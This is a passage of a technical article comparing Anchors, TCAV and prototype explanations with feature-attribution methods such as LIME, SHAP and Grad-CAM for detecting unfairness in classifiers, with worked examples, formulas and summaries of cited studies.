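# Anchors, TCAV and prototypes compared with feature attribution for finding unfairness in models

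## Feature attribution, fairness and three other ways to explain a model

Feature attribution explains a machine-learning model's prediction by giving each input feature (a column in a table, a word in a text, a pixel in an image) a score for its part in that prediction. Auditors use these scores to test for unfairness, reasoning that if a lending model relies on an applicant's sex, the sex column should get a large score. Three other kinds of explanation do not score features. Anchors gives an if-then rule, TCAV measures a model's sensitivity to a human concept such as gender, and prototypes explain a case by its resemblance to typical ones.

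### Fairness gaps and proxies

A classifier is a model that sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes. A bank's classifier takes the columns of a loan application and returns "approve" or "refuse", usually by computing a score and comparing it with a threshold. A protected attribute is a characteristic, such as sex or race, for which unequal treatment is suspect. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, argue that deleting the protected attribute's column before training is an ineffective precaution, because a model can predict the attribute from other columns. A feature, or column, that correlates with a protected attribute is called a proxy. Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, give ZIP code as a proxy for race and occupation as a proxy for gender.

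A fairness gap is the difference between groups in some measured outcome. The simplest is the gap in approval rate. Write $\hat{Y}=1$ for an approval and $A$ for the group; the gap is then

$$\Pr(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=0) - \Pr(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=1),$$

and when it is zero the classifier satisfies demographic parity. Hardt and colleagues object to this as a standard of fairness. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for loans, and 60 in each group would repay. The bank approves 60 men, of whom 54 would repay, and 60 women, of whom only 42 would. The approval rates match exactly, yet a man who would repay has a 90% chance of a loan and a woman who would repay has a 70% chance. Demographic parity can also condemn a classifier that makes no mistakes at all, since a perfect forecast of repayment yields unequal approval rates whenever the groups repay at unequal rates.

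Their alternative compares only people who should get the same answer. Equal opportunity requires the same approval rate in both groups among those who would repay ($Y=1$). In the example, the two rates differ by 20 percentage points, so the bank fails this test. Equalized odds adds the same requirement for those who would default. The gap there is 30 points, since the bank approves 6 of the 40 men who would default and 18 of the 40 women.

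### Use of an attribute and difference in outcome

An auditor can compute all of these gaps from each person's prediction, true outcome and group, without seeing how the model works. Hardt and colleagues call such measures "oblivious" and prove that they cannot distinguish some situations that people might judge quite differently. Two situations can produce identical statistics even when the attribute, the features and the outcome depend on one another differently in each. This limit is the main reason for bringing explanations into a fairness audit.

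It also means that an audit has to answer two questions, which people often treat as one. The first is whether the model uses the protected attribute, so that changing only that attribute would change the output. The second is whether outcomes differ between groups.

Either can be true without the other. A model that has no sex column cannot use sex in this sense. But if it approves every engineer and refuses everyone else, and 70% of the male applicants are engineers against 30% of the female, the approval rates differ by 40 points. The repair that Hardt and colleagues propose for an unfair score is an example of the opposite case. It keeps the score but sets a separate threshold for each group, so that people who would repay have equal chances of approval. The repaired classifier takes every applicant's group as an input to close the gap. A bank could equalise plain approval rates the same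 way.

A model that reconstructs sex from twenty proxy columns and acts on the result is using sex in any ordinary sense, though there is no sex column to change. Whether the engineer rule counts as use of sex or as legitimate use of occupation is a judgement about lending that statistics can't settle. Popoola and Sheppard, whose survey covers more than 300 publications, report that across eight datasets, some models with fair outcomes had explanations that differed between comparable people in different groups, while others had even-handed explanations but discriminatory outcomes.

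### How attribution methods score features

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, which replaces a complicated model with a simple one that is roughly right near a single case. For a text, LIME makes thousands of altered copies by deleting words at random and runs the classifier on each. It gives a copy at distance $D$ from the original a weight of $\exp(-D^2/\sigma^2)$, so closer copies count more. It then fits a linear formula to the classifier's outputs, using only a handful of words, and the coefficients are the words' scores. For images, it greys out patches of similar pixels instead of deleting words. The altered copies make up the perturbation distribution, the set of inputs on which the explanation method queries the model. LIME can be very effective when the fault lies in a single feature. Ribeiro and colleagues explained a classifier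 that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy, and found that it relied on the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re". "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

SHAP takes its scores from cooperative game theory, where the Shapley value divides a joint payoff among players. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, treat the features as players and the prediction as the payoff. Let $v(S)$ be the model's expected output given only the values of the features in a set $S$. The score of feature $i$, out of a full set $F$, is

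$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)\bigr].$$

The score for feature $i$ is the average change in the model's expected output when that feature is revealed, taken over every possible order of revealing the features one at a time. The scores and the model's average output add up to the prediction. Lundberg and Lee prove that this is the only additive method with this property and two others: a missing feature scores zero, and a feature's score never falls when a change to the model increases that feature's contribution. The number of feature subsets doubles with each extra feature, so in practice software estimates the scores.

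The scores depend on how "expected output given only some features" is defined, and the choice matters a good deal for fairness. Suppose equal numbers of men and women apply to the model that approves only engineers, and we add a sex column that the model ignores. The average output is 0.5, and the output for a male engineer is 1. Learning first that he is a man raises the expected output to 0.7, because 70% of male applicants are engineers. Learning it after his occupation adds nothing. Averaging the two orders gives sex a score of 0.1 and occupation 0.4, although the model never uses sex. Many implementations instead assume that features are independent, which Lundberg and Lee offer as an optional simplification. Under that assumption, occupation scores 0.5 and sex scores 0, even though the approval rate is 40 points higher for men than for women.

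*Biased Models Have Biased Explanations* (Jain, Reddy and Ghosh, 2020) makes this mistake by treating a negligible SHAP value for the protected attribute as equivalent to demographic parity. The engineer rule shows that the SHAP value can be negligible without parity, and group-specific thresholds show that approval rates can be equal even when the attribute affects the prediction. The paper's test case was COMPAS, a commercial score for the risk that a defendant will reoffend. Jain, Reddy and Ghosh had no access to COMPAS, so they trained a model to imitate it. In that model, the average size of the SHAP value for race was 0.05, against 0.01 after they shuffled race at random. The difference is decent evidence that their model uses race, but the model may be using race in place of inputs that only COMPAS has.

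For images, the usual attribution is a heatmap laid over the picture. The earliest and simplest kind, from *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013), uses the derivative of a class's score with respect to each pixel. A pixel is bright if a tiny change to it would change the score a lot. One backward pass through the network produces the whole map. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) uses the last layer of the network that still preserves positions in the image. That layer consists of many small grids, each recording where a learned pattern occurs. Grad-CAM weights each grid by the average gradient of the class score across it, adds the grids together and discards negative values. The resulting map is coarse, 14 by 14 cells in the paper's networks, but it shows regions such as a face or a cat more clearly than a pixel-level map does.

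### Suspected weaknesses for fairness work

The first complaint is that feature attribution scores individual inputs, such as pixels, while people's objections to a model are usually about concepts. They object to a hiring model because it relies on gender, which in a photograph is spread over hair, clothes, jawline and much else. Ribeiro and colleagues concede a version of this point about LIME. If a model labels every sepia-toned photograph "retro", no list of present and absent patches can express the reason, because the tint is everywhere. The complaint is weaker for tabular data, where sex or its proxies may each have a column, but the same problem returns when a model combines twenty weak proxies.

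Most attributions also describe a single prediction, whereas discrimination is a pattern across many. An auditor can average attributions, as Jain and colleagues did with SHAP. Ribeiro and colleagues also provide a procedure that picks a small, varied set of LIME explanations for a person to read. This works acceptably on tabular data but is harder on photographs, because the same position may show an ear in one picture and a wall in the next. Ribeiro and colleagues left open how to compare patches across images.

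LIME's formula holds near the explained case, and the width $\sigma$ determines how near, but the resulting bar chart doesn't show where it stops holding. Ribeiro and colleagues warn that a feature can matter locally and not globally, or the reverse. A near-zero score for sex on one loan application is therefore weak evidence about how the model uses sex for an applicant with half the income, but a loan officer could easily give it too much weight.

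The methods also rank features differently. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, cite a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. They trace much of the disagreement to assumptions like those that separated the two SHAP calculations above, and conclude that every attribution method makes such assumptions. An auditor's choice of software can therefore determine whether the protected attribute ranks near the top.

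### Three alternatives and a claim

Anchors, which the inventors of LIME published in 2018, makes clear which other cases an explanation covers. It explains a prediction with a rule that is sufficient for it, such as "income above 50,000 and at least a bachelor's degree". When the rule holds, the model almost always gives the same result, and a reader can check whether it applies to the next applicant. If the rule contains "sex = male", readers at least have a plain statement they can debate.

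TCAV (Testing with Concept Activation Vectors) tests a concept that the auditor chooses. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) have the auditor collect examples of the concept, such as photographs of women, and find the direction in the network's internal activations that separates them from other pictures. TCAV then measures whether the score of a class rises along that direction and gives one number for the whole class. Prototypes show which known case, or part of a case, the new one resembles. Doctors and judges often reason from precedents, so this form of explanation is familiar, even if the particular precedent is open to question.

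Kim and colleagues make the strongest case against attribution. Pixels do not correspond to the ideas people think in; a heatmap covers one picture, so that a person must inspect many to reach a conclusion about a class; and the user has no say in which concept the map picks up. If they are right, attributions should be poor at exposing conceptual bias, meaning a model's reliance on a human-level idea, such as gender, that need not be any single input feature. (Popoola and Sheppard use the same phrase for something else, the cultural assumptions in a choice of concepts.)

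The heatmap literature itself contains a counterexample. Selvaraju and colleagues trained a network to tell doctors from nurses, using the top 250 images for each from a search engine. It did well on other images from that source but reached only 82% accuracy on their test set. Grad-CAM maps highlighted faces and hairstyles, and the network was labelling several female doctors as nurses and male nurses as doctors. The team counted the training images and found that 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women, which explained the errors. After they added male nurses and female doctors, keeping the classes the same size, accuracy on a more balanced test set was 90%.

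An attribution method helped expose a gender bias even though gender is not an input feature. Its map showed a face and some hair, and people inferred gender from them, helped by a familiar stereotype and by errors consistent with it. Attributions could therefore miss a bias either because the scores contain no trace of it or because people don't recognise the trace. The claim to test is that concept-level explanations reveal bias that attributions miss for either reason.

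## How Anchors finds a rule and what the rule guarantees

*Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) illustrates its sufficient rules, called anchors, with a neural network that classifies reviews as positive or negative. The network classifies the sentence "This movie is not bad" as positive, and the anchor for that prediction is the words "not" and "bad". When a sentence contains both, the network almost always classifies it as positive, whatever the other words are. When either is missing, the rule does not apply, and a careful reader makes no prediction. LIME gives "not" a positive score in the same sentence, which would mislead anyone who applied that score to a sentence containing "not good".

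### Precision, coverage and the search problem

Let $f$ be the model, $x$ the case to explain and $A$ a rule that $x$ satisfies. Like LIME, the method queries the model on altered copies $z$ of $x$ from a perturbation distribution $\mathcal{D}$. The precision of the rule is the share of copies satisfying it that get the same prediction as $x$:

$$\mathrm{prec}(A) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \mathcal{D}(\cdot \mid A)}\bigl[\mathbf{1}_{f(z)=f(x)}\bigr].$$

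The coverage of a rule $A$ is the share of all copies that satisfy it, $\mathrm{cov}(A) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \mathcal{D}}[A(z)]$, where $A(z)$ is 1 if the rule holds for $z$ and 0 otherwise.

The sampler makes copies differently for text, tables and images. For text, it keeps the words in the rule and replaces other words with random ones of the same part of speech, favouring words close in meaning to the originals. For a table, it keeps the columns in the rule and fills in the rest from a random row of real data. For an image, it keeps the patches in the rule and pastes another photograph over everything else. Ribeiro and colleagues admit that the resulting pictures are bizarre.

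High precision is easy to get on its own. A rule that lists every feature of $x$ has perfect precision, but it applies to nobody else. The method therefore looks for the rule with the widest coverage among those whose precision reaches a threshold $\tau$, which the paper sets at 0.95. Nobody can compute the precision exactly for an arbitrary model, so the method estimates it from samples and asks only that the threshold hold with high probability:

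$$\max_{A} \ \mathrm{cov}(A) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \Pr\bigl(\mathrm{prec}(A) \ge \tau\bigr) \ge 1-\delta.$$

Most data allows too many rules to try them all. A table with 12 columns allows 4,096 combinations of conditions, but a review of 100 different words allows about $10^{30}$.

### Growing a rule one condition at a time

The search starts from the empty rule, which applies to every input, and adds one condition per round. For "This movie is not bad", the first round has five candidates, one for each word. Neither "not" nor "bad" reaches 95% precision alone, because the sampler can still produce sentences with "not good" when only "not" is fixed, and sentences with "very bad" when only "bad" is fixed. The second round adds another word to each candidate kept from the first, and the pair "not" and "bad" reaches 95%.

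In each round, the algorithm has to find the most precise candidate rules with as few queries to the model as possible. Ribeiro and colleagues treat this as a bandit problem, in which a gambler chooses among slot machines with unknown payouts. Each candidate rule is a machine. To play it, the algorithm draws one altered copy that satisfies the rule and queries the model. The payout is 1 if the prediction matches and 0 if it doesn't, so the rule's precision is its long-run average payout.

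Anchors chooses which candidate rules to sample using an existing algorithm called KL-LUCB, which keeps a confidence interval around each candidate's estimated precision. At every step it samples two candidates: the one with the highest estimate so far, and whichever other candidate has the highest upper bound, since that one is most likely to overtake the first. It stops when the second candidate's upper bound exceeds the first's lower bound by no more than a tolerance $\varepsilon$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the first candidate's true precision is then within $\varepsilon$ of the best candidate's.

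The "KL" refers to the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which sets the width of the intervals. If a share $\hat{p}$ of $n$ samples matched, the interval contains every value $q$ for which $n \cdot d(\hat{p}, q) \le \beta$, where

$$d(p,q) = p \ln\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q}$$

and $\beta$ grows as the user demands more confidence. An earlier version of the method, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) presented at a workshop in *Nothing Else Matters*, used Hoeffding bounds, whose width does not depend on $\hat{p}$. KL intervals are narrower near 0 and 1, and good anchors have precisions near 1. With 98 matches in 100 samples and $\beta = 5$, the lower limit is about 0.90, against 0.82 for Hoeffding. The algorithm can therefore accept a good rule after fewer queries.

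The final version of Anchors uses a beam search, which carries the ten best candidates from each round into the next. If it kept only the best one, it could not undo a poor first choice, and it would stop at the first short rule that passed, even if another rule had wider coverage. With a five-word sentence, all the one-word rules survive, so the search is certain to try "not" and "bad" together. Among the rules that pass the threshold, it keeps the one with the widest coverage. It also discards any candidate with less coverage than that rule, because adding conditions can only shrink coverage. The search always finishes, since in the worst case it returns the rule that lists every feature.

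### What the threshold applies to

The 95% refers to precision on the altered copies from the sampler, and precision on real cases can differ. When Ribeiro and colleagues checked anchors against held-out real data, two of nine combinations of dataset and model averaged slightly less than 95%. *REASONX* (State, Ruggieri and Turini, 2026) reports an average precision of 93.0% for Anchors on census records with the same threshold. These shortfalls are small, and it matters more for a fairness audit that the sampler determines whether a protected attribute can enter a rule at all.

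In the earlier example, the model approves only engineers, who make up half of all applicants and 70% of the men. To test the rule "sex = male" for an approved man, the tabular sampler sets sex to male and copies the other columns from a random applicant of either sex. Half of the copies are engineers, so the precision is 50%, the same as for the empty rule. A sampler that drew only real male applicants would give 70%. The two SHAP calculations for this model differed because of the same choice. With the sampler that Ribeiro and colleagues use, fixing a column that the model ignores never changes a rule's true precision, so a sex condition is better evidence that the model uses the sex column. However, the whole anchor will be "occupation = engineer", which does not show the 40-point gap in approvals between men and women. To find that gap, an auditor has to count the men and women whom the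 rule covers.

The sampler also creates rows describing people who could not exist, such as a woman whose relationship status is "husband". The model's answers for these rows count towards precision as much as any others.

### Simulated users

A useful explanation should let a person who has read it predict the model's output on new cases. Ribeiro and colleagues tested this both with people and with simulated users. For the simulations, they trained three kinds of model on each of three tabular datasets, to predict whether an adult earns over $50,000, whether a released prisoner is rearrested, or whether a loan goes bad. Each simulated user was given one explanation and used it to predict the model's output on held-out cases. The anchor user made a prediction only when the rule applied. A "naive" LIME user applied LIME's formula to every case, however different from the explained one. A third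 user applied LIME's formula only when its answer was confident enough, with the cut-off tuned so that this user's precision equalled the anchor user's.

| Dataset | Model | Precision, anchors (%) | Precision, naive LIME (%) | Coverage, anchors (%) | Coverage, tuned LIME (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | Logistic regression | 95.6 | 81.0 | 10.7 | 21.6 |
| Income | Boosted trees | 96.2 | 81.0 | 9.7 | 20.2 |
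| Income | Neural network | 95.6 | 79.6 | 7.6 | 17.3 |
| Rearrest | Logistic regression | 95.8 | 76.6 | 6.8 | 17.3 |
| Rearrest | Boosted trees | 94.8 | 71.7 | 4.8 | 2.6 |
| Rearrest | Neural network | 93.4 | 65.7 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| Loans | Logistic regression | 99.7 | 80.2 | 28.6 | 12.2 |
| Loans | Boosted trees | 99.3 | 79.9 | 28.4 | 9.1 |
| Loans | Neural network | 96.7 | 77.0 | 16.6 | 5.4 |

Anchor precision ranged from 93.4% to 99.7%, against 65.7% to 81.0% for naive LIME. The gap overstates the difference between the methods, because naive LIME applies a local formula everywhere, which LIME's inventors never recommended. It shows how far a reader can go wrong by not knowing where an explanation stops applying. Tuned LIME is a fairer comparison in one respect, but it is unrealistic because no user could find the right cut-off without looking at the test answers. At equal precision, tuned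 LIME covered more cases than anchors in five of the nine combinations.

The coverage figures matter more for an audit. A single anchor applied to between 1.1% and 28.6% of cases, and for the neural network on the rearrest data, it left almost 99% of people unexplained.

Reading several rules helps if they are well chosen. Ribeiro and colleagues choose them greedily, starting with the rule that covers the most cases and then repeatedly adding the rule that covers the most cases not yet covered. A rule adds no more coverage later in this process than it would have added earlier. This property, called submodularity, guarantees that greedy choice reaches at least 63% of the best possible total. On the rearrest data with boosted trees, where the average rule covers 4.8% of cases, ten chosen rules covered about half. In the 2016 workshop paper, two rules covered 65% of cases on income data and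 81% on hospital readmissions, though Ribeiro and colleagues note that the models there behave simply over much of the input space.

This procedure is risky for fairness work because it favors rules that cover many cases. A rule that describes how the model treats a small minority adds few cases, so the procedure selects it late or not at all. An auditor could run the selection separately within each group, which takes little computation once the rules exist.

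### Attributes that a sufficient rule leaves out

An anchor lists conditions that are enough for a prediction, not everything the model uses, so it can omit a protected attribute that the model relies on. Lopardo and Garreau (2022), in *Comparing Feature Importance and Rule Extraction for Interpretability on Text Data*, show this kind of omission on models simple enough that the right answer is known. One of their classifiers calls a review positive if it contains both "not" and "bad", or if it contains "good". For a review containing all three words, LIME gave weight to all three, with the most on "good". Anchors returned only "good", because that word is sufficient and a one-word rule is shorter than a two-word rule. Similarly, if a model approves applicants who have a high income or are male, the anchor for a rich man could mention only his income, even though the model approves poorer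 men and refuses poorer women.

Another of their examples is a classifier that requires both "very" and "good". For a sentence with four copies of "very", the anchor contained both words. With a fifth copy, the anchor contained only "good", although the classifier had not changed. In the version they tested, the sampler blanks out each word outside the rule with probability one half, and it treats each copy of a repeated word separately. Under the rule "good", the chance that all four copies of "very" are blanked out is 1/16, so the precision is 93.75%, just below the threshold. With five copies, the chance is 1/32 and the precision is 96.9%, so "good" meets the threshold without "very". LIME removes all copies of a word together, so repetition did not affect it.

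The same arithmetic applies to small groups of people. Suppose a model refuses every member of an ethnic minority that makes up 4% of the data, and approves everyone else with a high income. The rule "high income" then has a precision of 96%, which passes the 95% threshold, so ethnicity need not appear in the explanation of any approved applicant. The exceptions that the threshold permits can all belong to one group. An anchor for a refused member of the minority would be far more revealing, because ethnicity alone would guarantee the refusal.

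Anchors also tends to leave out an attribute that counts against a person if the model still decides in their favor. Lopardo and Garreau built a logistic model in which "good" had a weight of +5 and "love" a weight of −1. LIME reported both words, while Anchors reported only "good". The search adds conditions to raise a rule's precision, and a condition that makes the prediction less likely lowers it. If a lender's model gives women lower scores because of their sex, the anchors for approved women will not show it, whereas a LIME chart could show a negative bar for sex. An auditor who uses Anchors should therefore explain refusals in every group.

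Lopardo and Garreau also measured how often the methods find the words that matter most. They used logistic models, whose coefficients give a true ranking, and compared each anchor with the same number of top-ranked words. The average overlap (shared words divided by all words in either list) was 0.67 on restaurant reviews, 0.29 on Yelp reviews and 0.22 on film reviews. LIME did better. The test is somewhat unfair to Anchors, which does not rank words, but an auditor who wants to know which features a model relies on needs something close to that ranking.

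### Rules that list almost everything

The opposite failure occurs near a decision boundary, where a small change to a case would alter its prediction. Ribeiro and colleagues give an example from the income data of a married white man, aged between 29 and 37, who is a high-school graduate in a blue-collar job. The model gave him a 57% chance of earning over $50,000. His anchor has conditions on nine of the twelve columns: country, capital loss, race, relationship, marital status, age, sex, education and occupation.

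The rule includes race and sex, but it also includes nearly everything else, so it doesn't show that the model requires a person to be white and male before predicting a good salary. When almost any change could tip the prediction, even a weak influence is enough to put a column in the rule, and the rule doesn't show which influences are weak. Chance may also affect which of several close candidates gets in, because the default tolerance of 0.1 lets the search choose a condition up to ten percentage points less precise than the best one. Ribeiro and colleagues conclude that such a rule reveals little except that the decision boundary is close, and that a LIME chart may be preferable in such cases.

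A protected attribute in a rule of two or three conditions is stronger evidence, since the search had many other conditions to choose from. In either case, the auditor can check directly by deleting the condition and measuring the precision again. If precision falls from 96% to 60% without "sex = male", sex matters a great deal for that prediction. If it falls to 94%, the condition added only the small amount of precision the rule needed to reach the threshold.

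### Rules that contradict each other

Two anchors can apply to the same person and give opposite predictions. Ribeiro and colleagues thought this unlikely in practice, because each rule has high precision and the selection procedure discourages overlap. Siala, Planes and Marques-Silva (2025) tested this in *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations* by repeating the original set-up on the same three datasets with four kinds of model. They generated an anchor for every validation case, then used a logic solver to check whether any input could satisfy two rules with different predictions. They found such conflicts in all twelve combinations of dataset and model. Among pairs of rules with different predictions, the share that conflicted ranged from 0.25% for a random forest on the rearrest data to 9.38% for logistic regression on the loan data. The longest rules had between 12 and 17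 conditions.

The solver checks only whether a conflicting input is possible under its constraints, not whether any such person exists. Those constraints covered one column at a time. They ruled out a person who is both over 30 and exactly 17, but the solver could still count an overlap that only a female husband would occupy. The percentages therefore don't estimate how many real applicants fall under contradictory rules. The conflicts also don't show that the precision figures were wrong. The model gives each applicant one answer, so anyone in the overlap is an exception to one of the two rules, and each rule is allowed some exceptions.

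Siala and colleagues suggest that better models produce fewer conflicts. The loan data fit this poorly, since logistic regression had the most conflicts even though its accuracy was within 0.1 points of the best model's. When rules conflict, a lender could show a refused applicant a rule that explains her refusal, and she could point to another of the lender's rules under which she should have been approved.

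### When an anchor is informative at all

A more basic doubt is whether a rule with exceptions tells its reader anything about a complicated model. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, give the question a precise form. Suppose the auditor knows only that the model belongs to some class $\mathcal{F}$ and has seen its prediction for $x$. Some set of models in $\mathcal{F}$ is consistent with that prediction, and a smaller set is consistent with the explanation as well. They call the explanation informative if the smaller set is also less complex, as measured by its Rademacher complexity:

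$$R_n(\mathcal{F}) = \mathbb{E}\,\sup_{g \in \mathcal{F}} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \sigma_i\, g(x_i),$$

where the $x_i$ are $n$ random inputs and each $\sigma_i$ is a coin flip between $+1$ and $-1$. The quantity is high when the class contains a model to match almost any random labelling. An informative explanation makes some labellings harder to match.

For decision trees of unlimited depth, an anchor with precision below 1 is not informative. If any finite set of inputs in the rule's region is labelled at random, a deep enough tree can put each input in its own leaf with the required label. Those leaves can be so small that the precision over the whole region stays at exactly the stated figure, so the anchor excludes no labelling of those inputs. A perfect anchor, with precision 1 and some coverage, is always informative, because no input in its region can have the other label. If the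 trees have limited depth, imperfect anchors are also informative when $n$ is large enough, because the number of leaves is limited and a tree that uses them all to match the labels has none left for adjusting the precision.

Anchors has no general advantage over attribution here. Günther and colleagues prove that SHAP, like Anchors, is uninformative on trees of unlimited depth and informative on shallow ones. Only perfect anchors, which hold without exception, remain informative on trees of unlimited depth, but sampling can't prove that an anchor is perfect because a finite number of matches never rules out a rare exception.

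Their definition is demanding. Learning that 95% of the altered copies with a high income are approved is relevant to fairness, because fairness gaps are differences between proportions. But the proportion doesn't show how the model treats any particular person in the region, and the same weakness let the 4% minority disappear. Real trees have limited depth, so the favourable theorem applies to them, but it doesn't measure how much an anchor reveals. Günther and colleagues leave that measurement to future work. They conclude that explanations of this kind are hard to accept for auditing unless the developer also vouches that the model is simple or that nearby cases get similar explanations. This conclusion is persuasive for an outsider who receives only the explanations. An auditor who can query the model can learn more, because she can measure each group's approval rate inside the rule's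 region.

### Running time and recent speed-ups

The bandit algorithm reduces the number of queries, but a search still needs many, so its running time depends mostly on how fast the model makes predictions. In *MAnchors*, Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026) timed the original method on several models. On income data, an explanation took 0.18 seconds for boosted trees, 0.23 for a small neural network and 8.5 for a random forest. An explanation for an image classifier took about a minute. When Llama 3, a language model with 8 billion parameters, classified the sentiment of short reviews, an explanation took 513 seconds on average. At that rate, explaining 1,000 predictions one after another takes about six days. LIME is usually faster on long texts. On film reviews, Lopardo and Garreau recorded 0.73 seconds for LIME and 34 for Anchors, with very wide variation between reviews.

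Yu and colleagues speed up Anchors by reusing rules from earlier searches. During each search, their version stores an intermediate rule that has reached 80% precision and still has wide coverage. When a new case resembles an earlier one, it retrieves the stored rule, replaces each condition with the closest equivalent in the new case, and continues the search from there. For example, "best" in one review might become "nice" in another. This made explanations 1.69 to 8.74 times faster, with the largest gain on Llama 3, where the average time fell to 59 seconds.

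To get rules faster, State and colleagues train a decision tree once to imitate the model and read the rules off it. On the income data, this was 10 to 100 times faster than Anchors, and the rules were on average more precise and covered more cases. However, with a tree of depth three and a required confidence of 95%, the method returned a rule for only 70% of cases, while Anchors always returned one. The averages for precision and coverage leave out the 30% of cases without a rule.

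On Llama 3, reusing rules lowered average coverage from 0.10 to 0.09 and lengthened the average rule from 4.3 words to 5.4. Yu and colleagues attribute the extra length to imperfect matches, which leave conditions in the rule that suit the earlier case better than the new one. They report using $\delta = 0.6$, where the original paper used 0.05. By the formula above, this guarantees only a 40% probability that a rule meets the precision threshold, although the measured precision was nearly the same as that of ordinary Anchors. A condition on race or sex in an accelerated rule could still be left over from the explanation of an earlier case, so the auditor should delete it and measure the precision again before interpreting it.

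## How TCAV measures sensitivity to a concept

The conditions in an anchor for a photograph are patches of the picture, not concepts such as "woman". TCAV can test a network's sensitivity to such a concept, but unlike Anchors, it requires the auditor to read the network's internal activations and compute gradients through it. She doesn't have to retrain the network.

### From example pictures to a score

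Suppose an auditor wants to know whether an image classifier's "nurse" score depends on gender. She collects photographs of women as concept examples, and a set of random photographs. The network doesn't need to have been trained with "woman" as a label. Kim and colleagues used as few as 30 pictures from a search engine for one set of concepts, and they note that curated collections already exist for gender and other protected groups.

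She then runs both sets through the network and records the activations at one layer $l$, which are the numbers that layer passes to the next. For a picture $x$, they form a vector $f_l(x)$. Next she trains a linear classifier to separate the activations for the pictures of women from those for the random pictures. The concept activation vector, or CAV, is the vector perpendicular to the classifier's flat boundary (its normal), scaled to length 1 and pointing to the concept's side.

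Let $h_{l,k}$ be the rest of the network, which turns activations at layer $l$ into the score for class $k$. The sensitivity of that score to concept $C$ is the directional derivative along the CAV $v$:

$$S_{C,k,l}(x) = \lim_{\epsilon \to 0} \frac{h_{l,k}(f_l(x)+\epsilon v) - h_{l,k}(f_l(x))}{\epsilon} = \nabla h_{l,k}(f_l(x)) \cdot v.$$

TCAV computes one derivative for each picture, while a gradient heatmap computes the same kind of derivative for every pixel. The TCAV score is the share of pictures in the class whose derivative is positive.

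For an example small enough to do by hand, take a layer with two activations, the CAV (0.6, 0.8) and four photographs of nurses.

| Photograph | Gradient | Directional derivative | Positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0.5) | 0.6 + 0.4 = 1.0 | yes |
| B | (−1, 0.5) | −0.6 + 0.4 = −0.2 | no |
| C | (0.5, −0.2) | 0.3 − 0.16 = 0.14 | yes |
| D | (0.2, 0.1) | 0.12 + 0.08 = 0.2 | yes |

Three of the four derivatives are positive, so the TCAV score is 0.75. The score depends only on their signs. If B's derivative were −20, the score would still be 0.75, although the average derivative would be strongly negative. If all four derivatives were 0.001, the score would be 1. A high TCAV score for "woman" is therefore not evidence that gender has a large effect on the output.

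Kim and colleagues acknowledge that a measure could account for the size of the sensitivities. *Robust Semantic Interpretability* (2021) describes one that shifts the activations along the CAV and records how much the prediction changes. This suits a fairness audit better, because a shift that raises an approval probability from 0.50 to 0.51 calls for a different response than one that raises it to 0.90.

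Extreme scores can also be an artefact of the layer. Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) point out in *Explaining Explainability* that if the network has no nonlinearity after layer $l$, the gradient is the same for every picture. The derivatives then all have the same sign, and any single CAV, even a meaningless one, gets a score of exactly 0 or 1, so they leave such layers out.

### Repeated runs and the significance test

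Any two sets of pictures produce a CAV, even two random sets, so a CAV can be meaningless. To guard against this, Kim and colleagues keep the concept pictures fixed and repeat the procedure, typically 500 times, with a fresh set of random pictures each time. They then use a two-sided t-test to check whether the average score differs from 0.5, the value they expect from a concept with no consistent influence, and halve the significance threshold to correct for multiple tests.

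Nicolson and colleagues compare the concept's scores with scores from CAVs trained only on random pictures. They usually train 30 CAVs per concept and use Welch's t-test with a threshold of $p < 0.01$. Welch's test does not assume that the two groups of scores have equal variance. Comparing with random CAVs is the better test because it measures the chance level for that network and class instead of assuming it. In their experiments, the chance level was often very close to 0.5.

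Both versions of the test are easy to pass. With 500 runs, an average score of 0.52 and a standard deviation of 0.1 between runs, the standard error is about 0.0045. The average is then more than four standard errors from 0.5, even though a difference of 0.02 is of no practical interest. The test also accounts only for variation from the random draw. If most of the women in the concept set stand indoors, every run's CAV will partly represent "indoors", and this can make the score perfectly consistent across all 500 runs.

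### Woman against random pictures, and woman against man

Random photographs are a poor comparison set for gender because many contain no people. A classifier can therefore separate pictures of women from random pictures partly by detecting people. A high score for "nurse" might then mean only that pictures of nurses have people in them.

Kim and colleagues provide relative CAVs for such cases. The auditor trains the classifier to separate women from men. *Concept Boundary Vectors* (2024) describes the result as a vector pointing from the activations of one concept towards those of the other. Features the two sets share, such as the presence of a face, don't help to separate them and so have little effect on the vector. Swapping the sets reverses the vector, so a score of 0.8 for woman over man is also a score of 0.2 for man over woman (provided no derivative is exactly zero). An auditor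 should not report these as two findings. With more than two concepts, the auditor trains each one against all the others combined. For race, each group's vector therefore depends on which other groups the auditor included.

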